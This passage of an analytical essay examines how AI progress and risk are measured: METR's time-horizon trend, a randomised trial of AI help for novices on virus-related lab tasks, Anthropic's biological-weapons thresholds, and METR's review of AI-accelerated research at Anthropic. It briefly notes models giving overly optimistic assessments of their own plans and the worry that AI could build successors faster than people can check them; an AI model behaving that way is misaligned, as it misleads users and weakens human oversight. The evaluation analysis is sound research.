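An AI model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold jump. The new fits predicted results on unseen task families better than the logistic curve did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement in prediction came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly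 coincide for the strongest AI models, so this work gives little reason to revise the horizon of a model like Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model also accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent and had the success rates given by the logistic curve, an AI model would get the same result on every attempt at about 60% of tasks. The actual share was 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks. METR's bootstrap already allows for some of this dependence by redrawing whole tasks.

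They also found that METR's horizons track the estimated abilities (the αⱼ) almost perfectly. The chart may therefore work better as a ranking of AI models than as a measurement in hours. The nearly straight relationship may not continue beyond the longest tasks in METR's collection. A jump from one week to three would mean little if the relationship became flat again at a week, and a great deal if it became steep.

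### Why a trend can survive errors in its levels

Although a shared error in human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The reason is that METR's trend is exponential:

log₂(horizon) = a + m/d

Here m is the number of months since some starting date, and d is the doubling time. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 adds about 1.2 to every logarithm, which changes a but not d. If four AI models released four months apart have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the corrected values would be 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, which still double every four months.

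METR has always cared most about the rate of progress. Kwa writes that it doesn't matter whether 2019's GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because the long-run trend would look much the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is also about speed rather than the level of any one AI model.

Even with a robust doubling time, the date when an AI model will cross a threshold remains uncertain. A factor of 2.3 in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the crossing date moves by almost five months. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, but a doubling time 10% shorter or longer would put that growth anywhere from about 8 to 13 times.

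Errors that grow with task length matter more, because they change the slope of the trend. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks but double the true value for the longest, the doubling time over the whole range is off by only about 8%. But recent progress covers a much smaller range. An apparent rise from 1 hour to 12 hours is 3.6 doublings. If the 12 hours should be 6, the rise is only 2.6 doublings, and an apparent doubling time of 4 months is really about 5.5 months.

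Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. Kwa accepts the point. He puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, but notes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. The faster rate depends far more on the long tasks.

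ErnestScribbler identifies a similar possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones, and the trend would look slower than it is. The public data don't include who attempted which task, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that information.

### The November 2026 update

METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, after its old collection had become too easy for the best AI models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Earlier accounts of the chart gave a doubling time of four months, but the 10% difference is about as large as the changes ErnestScribbler got from varying the analysis, so it is weak evidence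 that progress has sped up again.

The new collection includes tasks at lengths where METR previously had to extrapolate, but most of the human times for these tasks are estimates because measuring them would take so much skilled work. Having four people attempt 30 week-long tasks, for example, would take 4,800 hours. The longest time horizons therefore depend even more on estimated human times than they did before.

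Kinniment and colleagues accompany the update with robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated difficulty. Such checks can show whether the trend depends on a particular curve or group of tasks, but an error shared by all the estimates is harder to find. If experts tend to think that a three-day task takes a week, every refit that uses their estimates will have the same error. Timing people on even a few of the longest tasks would help METR see whether the estimates err in one direction.

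Some of the new tasks require judgement, and METR cannot score them automatically. In one, AI models designed evaluations that METR might use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". The AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

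These results are a reason not to read "a working week" as a statement about all work. They are also hard to turn into a trend, because there are few such tasks and the ratings from METR's staff are themselves uncertain. METR's Matt Putz said that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### Whether the chart hides its uncertainty

Critics complain that people treat METR's chart as far more precise and general than it is. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR cites similar exponential trends in other domains as support. Witkin replied in the comments that the benchmarks behind those trends have many of the same flaws, including guessed human completion times, unrealistic tasks and developers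 who train their AI models for such tests. If he is right, agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence, as it is between climate models that share code.

Kwa agrees with much of this. He thinks many people overstate the precision of the horizons, and writes that he has "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also calls it pointless to care whether a new AI model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He defends METR's work by saying that it reports wide intervals and intends them to be taken seriously, and that estimating the trend requires much less precision than estimating individual horizons.

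METR found and corrected its own fitting mistake, and it published an analysis in which most of the alternatives lower its most impressive result, so it is hard to accuse METR of hiding its uncertainty. That criticism is fairer of the chart on its own, because the error bars cover only the sample of tasks and attempts. METR could add a second, wider bar for a plausible range of curves and human times.

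Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection, which wider error bars would not answer. The claim that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. In Nguyen and Fithian's flat region, for example, a tenfold jump means less improvement than a tenfold jump elsewhere. The narrower claim that AI models can complete longer and longer tasks of METR's kind doesn't need such a scale. But a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, and Kwa similarly warns that doubling the horizon does not double how much work people can automate.

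*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges METR's chart by comparing it with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI at work. Faisal reports that, at 80% success, these figures give horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam then estimated what METR's method would have given for the same AI models, using their scores on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times as long as the OpenAI horizon and 41 times as long as the Google one.

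A gap of that size can arise without any error in METR's measurements. Kwa had already reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 10% of an AI model's jobs were impossible, the model would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 22. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to use METR's horizons as estimates of what AI models can do in an ordinary workplace.

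Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. This matters more for METR's defence than the gap itself, since a constant gap wouldn't change the doubling time, but a growing one would mean that the horizon is rising more slowly on real work. Four months of data from one company can't establish that, especially if staff gave the AI models harder jobs as the models improved. OpenAI could test this by giving successive AI models the same sample of real jobs.

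## Biological misuse: from a trial result to a risk threshold

METR can give an AI model real software tasks and count how many it completes. Nobody can ethically run that kind of test for biological weapons, so developers have to infer the danger from safer experiments and decide which safeguards an AI model needs. The largest public experiment of this kind in a real laboratory is a randomised trial with beginners.

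### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the work did not know who was in which group.

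Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Some readers took this to mean that AI made no difference. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, is titled *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*. Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, is more careful in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describing a "positive trend" that was not statistically significant.

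### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, that interval gives a range from 1.6% to 17%, so the main result is compatible with AI making beginners far less successful or more than twice as successful. Only nine people finished the three tasks, and the AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

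Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They greatly overestimated how many beginners would finish. But their predictions imply that AI multiplies the completion rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval, so the trial didn't rule out that ratio.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small for such low completion rates. They calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. They would have needed more than 400 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting it.

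To get more information from the data, they combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model similar to the one the UK AI Security Institute designed for small tests of AI agents. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval depends on five tasks representing all similar ones, but other versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates.

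Other results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, one of the five, 69% of people succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference just missed statistical significance when Hong and colleagues counted people who attended too few sessions as failures, and reached it when they left those people out. "AI probably helped a little, and may have helped a lot or not at all" is a better summary of the trial than "AI didn't help".

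### From beginners in a laboratory to an attack

Uplift is the extra ability that an AI model gives someone. Even with a precise estimate of uplift for these beginners, a risk claim would need at least four more steps.

The people most likely to attempt an attack may not be beginners. The forum post argues that uplift for experts matters more, and some known cases fit that view. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable, not typical misuse, so they can't show how many attackers are experts.

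How much risk AI adds by helping someone depends on their chance of success without it, as well as on the relative uplift. Suppose AI doubles a beginner's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, and raises an expert's from 1% to 1.5%. The beginner's relative uplift is larger, but in absolute terms the expert's chance rises 5,000 times as much.

Experts may also make better use of AI because they notice when it is wrong. The AI models in the trial often recommended the wrong materials, and the beginners with AI requested the right ones about as often as those without it. The evidence on experts comes mainly from ratings. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic asked specialists to rate the AI model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated the model about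 as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and the third gave it 0.

AI models have also improved since the trial. OpenAI's o3, which the participants could use, scored 44% on the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 on an updated version, with a confidence interval, and 22% for human experts. But o3 beat the experts on this test too, and the trial still found no clear benefit for beginners. Nobody can therefore convert the 14-point difference between the two models into a completion rate.

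A wiki article, *Claude Mythos Preview*, summarises a trial closer to real use, in which people planned virology work on paper. They averaged 11.6 critical errors with only the internet, 6.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with the newer Mythos Preview. The article gives no uncertainty intervals. Fewer errors on paper are a good sign that the AI models improved, but they don't show how many people could carry out the plan.

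An attacker would have to complete a whole pathway, but Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. Small advantages can accumulate. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all five would become 5.4 times as likely. If AI helped with only one step, completing all five would become only 1.4 times as likely, and the attacker could still fail at the hardest of the other four. Specialists rated catastrophic scenarios they had developed with Mythos 5.1 as "largely feasible", but they were judging only plans.

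*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by Brent and McKelvey (2025) for the research organisation RAND, disputes the idea that hands-on skill is a reliable barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial partly supports their view, since more than half of the beginners learned to grow cells without AI, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But very few finished the whole sequence, so skill still seems to be an obstacle for most people.

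The last step, from the help a model gives to the harm that results, depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would be stopped and how many victims a successful attack would have. Nuclear engineers could calculate risk from failure records for pumps and valves, but biological attacks are so rare that a similar calculation would be mostly guesswork. Anthropic describes the risk from known weapons that remains with its safeguards in place as "low, but still not negligible".

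| Step | Evidence reported | Form |
|---|---|---|
| From beginners to likely attackers | Specialists' ratings of AI help; a few cases of misuse | Number for the help, nothing for the mix of attackers |
| From mid-2025 AI models to current ones | Test scores; errors in written plans | Numbers, some with a range |
| From single tasks to a whole pathway | Specialists' ratings of scenarios | Verbal judgement |
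| From help to harm | "Low, but still not negligible" | Verbal judgement |

Safeguards can also fail in ways that no capability test would reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to a security blog's reading of the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and revised its February verdict on known weapons, though the new rating was still no worse than "low". The gap is an example of completeness uncertainty, because the February assessment could not allow for a problem nobody knew about.

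### How Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts that even a well-resourced team would need in order to develop a new weapon.

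In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. The summary of its system card justifies the second judgement on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

The judgement on Opus 5.5 is therefore only as reliable as the one on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". Specialists found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, made errors that only an expert would catch, and gave overly optimistic assessments of its plans until someone challenged them. None of the specialists rated it equal to a world-leading expert.

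In another, less reassuring exercise, Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, had teams use Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. Five teams is a very small sample, and the task was defensive. But the higher threshold concerns replacing scarce expertise, so the result is evidence that Mythos 5.1 was fairly close to it.

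*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed the higher threshold. But the reviewers object that the decision depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no outsider had checked the overall conclusion. They also suspect weak elicitation on an automated design task, where they estimate that the human competitors had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A low score on that task may partly reflect this difference in resources.

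In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either, though the results had improved again. Mowshowitz quotes several of them from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the AI model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours available, and in another, 14 of 16 thought so. But Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

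The teams also had serious practical problems, some of which may have come from the software around the AI model rather than the model itself. If so, Mythos 5.2 is more capable than the exercise showed.

Mowshowitz accepted the verdict but doubted that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Comparing each AI model with the previous one can also miss how small gains add up. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had already called its decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2 each brought a modest improvement. If Mythos 5 was close to that threshold, the two improvements together could be enough to cross it, even though neither looks decisive by itself.

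Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of the higher threshold was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Replacing an expert is a stricter requirement than assisting one. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but it also wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reader using the older wording might well have put the model above the threshold.

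### Thresholds that need no probability

Anthropic's lower threshold is a precaution. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. It did not have to show that the model would help them, or estimate how likely an attack was.

This is reasonable when a mistake in one direction costs far more than a mistake in the other. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe that the safeguards would prevent, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worthwhile if

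p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the loss would be 100,000 times the cost of the safeguards, a developer should add them whenever p is above one in 100,000. Neither a trial with 153 people nor ten experts can show that p is lower than that. The developer can therefore decide without knowing whether p is one in 1,000 or one in 50.

OpenAI reasoned in a similar way about cybersecurity. In August 2026 it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI later concluded that Astra did have them. Evaluators can settle this question more directly than one about biology because they can let a model attack a practice network without hurting anyone.

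Precautionary filters that block weapons research also block some legitimate biology. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic cut the number of blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Fable 5 continued to refuse work in sensitive fields such as virology. To choose how much to block, a developer eventually needs at least a rough idea of p.

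A yes-or-no threshold also doesn't show how close the decision was. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, argues that the higher threshold is biased towards "not crossed". A developer can conclude that a model hasn't crossed it by pointing to one missing ability, but concluding that it has requires evidence about the whole process of developing a weapon, which nobody can ethically test.

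Suppose an AI model would need six abilities to help someone make a new weapon, and the developer is 80% sure that it has each one. If those judgements are independent, the chance that the model has all six, and so crosses the risk threshold, is 0.8⁶, or 26%. "Not crossed" is the more likely answer, but it has about a one in four chance of being wrong. A reader who sees only that answer can't distinguish this case from one where the chance of being wrong is 1%.

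The two thresholds therefore handle doubt in opposite ways. Anthropic treats an AI model as having reached the lower threshold if it can't rule that out, but as below the higher threshold if important weaknesses remain. The practical effect of this difference is limited because Anthropic still put extra restrictions on biology research in Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But no threshold required those restrictions, so outsiders can't predict when Anthropic would add or remove them.

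The post proposes that developers set intermediate warning levels in advance, based on things they can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task or how often they have to correct the AI model. The graders' time estimates could be one such measure. If Anthropic had already set a warning level at ten working days, the rise from 8.4 to 15 would have triggered it. But those estimates are only the graders' opinions, so an AI model near the warning level could fall on either side of it depending on who did the grading.

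## AI-accelerated research at Anthropic: a claim with redacted evidence

Besides its two thresholds for weapons, Anthropic has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the company's safety policy says Anthropic meets this threshold once it sees its AI models improving, or expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs. The worry is that AI models could help build their successors faster than people can check them.

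Much of the evidence about the factor of two is a trade secret, although the figure sounds easier to verify than whether an AI model can replace a weapons expert. Anthropic let METR examine this evidence from August to October 2026. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, without most of the evidence it had found most informative.

### What METR estimated and what Anthropic removed

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing used to train an AI model), staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimates:

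| Quantity | Estimate | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8; 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
| The same comparison with all developers' AI models | 1.4 times | Two possible explanations for the lower figure |
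| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain", with no range |

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the first row is a judgement based on everything METR saw, and the team was not unanimous about it. The second row is calculated from benchmark scores. Both concern tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, and METR is uncertain how such tasks relate to broader, messier work.

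METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers do not get the analysis behind that conclusion. Cotra says that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure in some detail but can hardly examine the 80% figure.

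The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

### A ratio of two slopes

The response in METR's calculation is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The acceleration is the index's growth per year after October 2025 divided by its growth per year before:

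acceleration = new slope / old slope

The index on METR's chart has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026). A ratio of 1.9 between the recent and earlier rates implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was 18 points a year, the recent rate would be only 1.6 times as fast.

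According to Brinsa, the 95% interval covers uncertainty in each AI model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal AI models raised it to 1.9. Adding other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

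The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Suppose an AI model improves from 60% to 80% on an easy benchmark in one year, and from 10% to 30% on a hard one in the next. Whether progress sped up depends on how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty, and scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about that gap. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumption, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. This wider range is a better guide to the uncertainty in the index result than the 95% interval.

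The tests in the index also change sometimes. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated the score from 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that all the values on the new chart shifted slightly. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so new gains may show up less clearly.

Even with the index fixed, shapes other than a steeper line also fit the scores. The scores could have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then continued rising at the old pace. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the newest internal models. But dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a one-time jump doesn't make later scores rise any faster.

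### The pace without AI help

To say that AI caused most of the acceleration, METR has to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which no benchmark measures.

The writer nostalgebraist proposes a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began training "reasoning" models to work through a problem before answering. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because it got the benefits of the same training later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

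METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but it believes AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Both can be true if the boost from new training methods faded as AI help increased, though a single slope fitted to the whole year can't show such a change. More data would help separate the explanations. If nostalgebraist is right, the slope should stay roughly where it is, whereas growing AI help should make it steeper unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate.

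Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a company whose researchers have more ideas has good reason to buy more. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli uses this model:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

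If AI multiplies the effective labour and the company scales up experiment compute by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives AI about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Some of this dispute is about what "without AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, it would have had neither the speedup nor the extra compute without AI, and 80% could still be right. If it would have bought the compute anyway, Tadepalli's figure is closer to correct. A developer that attributes a percentage to AI should state which case it is assuming.

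### Outsiders' estimates of training compute

Anthropic showed in December how uncertain outside estimates of its training compute are. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the same on social media and added that many models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

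Researchers use such estimates to calculate algorithmic progress, the reduction in compute needed for a given ability as training methods improve. Epoch AI describes combining the trend in capabilities with data on training compute, then separating the gains due to more compute from those due to better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

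Suppose a developer's AI models improved in one year as much as they would have with 24 times the compute and the old methods. If outsiders think training compute grew fourfold, they will attribute the remaining factor of six to better methods. If compute in fact only doubled, better methods account for a factor of 12.

Overestimates of compute hide algorithmic progress only if they get proportionally larger over time. If outsiders always guess twice the true compute, their estimate of its growth rate is still right. Similarly, getting human times wrong by a constant factor doesn't change METR's doubling time.

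Random errors do the opposite, because they make compute seem to matter less, as the botanist's thermometer did with temperature. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute truly adds 10 points to a score, compute grows fourfold a year, and methods improve sixfold a year. The score then rises by 13.8 points a year. If noise makes a tenfold increase appear to add only 8 points, an analyst will credit compute with 4.8 points and better methods with the other 9. At 8 points per tenfold increase, those 9 points look like a 13-fold improvement in methods instead of a sixfold one.

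Kaplan's statement gives the usual direction of the outsiders' errors, but not how large the errors were for each model or whether they grew. It is therefore a reason to distrust existing estimates of algorithmic progress for Anthropic, but it isn't enough to correct them. The limit of 10²⁶ also doesn't apply to every model. A commenter on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Mythos and Fable may well have used more.

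METR saw the company's own compute data, so its assessment doesn't depend on these guesses. Some conclusions that others draw from it do. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more. Let C be the yearly gain from more training compute and A the gain from better methods, both measured in powers of ten. If C stays the same while total progress doubles, methods must improve faster by a factor of

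2 + C/A

If compute and methods contributed equally in the past, that factor is 3. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally in finding better methods, so labour has to speed up by the square of 3, or 9 times. But Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities. If methods contributed three times as much as compute, the factor is only 2.3 and the required labour speed-up is about 5.4.

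Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find as research advances, and calls the result very uncertain. That estimate fits a figure from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal emoji polls on the company's chat system that the best internal AI model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

The effect appears smaller when estimated from the amount of code merged. In July, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and the two halves of the job combine as labour and compute do in Cotra's model, eight times the code would make a researcher about 2.8 (√8) times as productive. This estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. It also leaves out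 any help AI gives with the rest of the job, so the figure could be higher.

### A trial on one task

Randomised trials avoid some of these assumptions, but researchers are finding it harder to recruit people who will work without AI. METR's first trial found that AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusts the results of its second trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit of AI too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure how much time developers spent on a task when they ran several AI agents at once.

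METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR reports a 95% confidence interval for the speed-up, but everyone worked on the same task, so no interval from the pilot can account for variation between tasks.

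The 1.8 figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also counts only the time people spent working, and a researcher who finishes a script in half the time may still have to wait days for an experiment to run. The similarity to METR's factor of two appears to be a coincidence, because one number measures people's speed on a task and the other measures how fast a company's AI models improve.

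The design could still be useful as AI models improve. If METR compares each new model with the one before, it can multiply the results to estimate the gain over several generations. Errors would also multiply, so if each of three comparisons overstated the speed-up by 20%, the combined figure would be 73% too high.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's treatment of this risk in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. The report put the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research at "very low". METR agreed with this conclusion because of other evidence, but did not accept Anthropic's case for it, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

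According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk "low" by August, but with less conviction than before because AI models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Brinsa quotes the public report as saying that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

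A private version that METR read was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

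METR was right about this. Anthropic may have honestly believed that the true figure was below two, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The company recorded its doubt but left it out of the public conclusion, as scientists in all seven audited fields tend to do. The omission mattered more here because the threshold was exactly two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the AI models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

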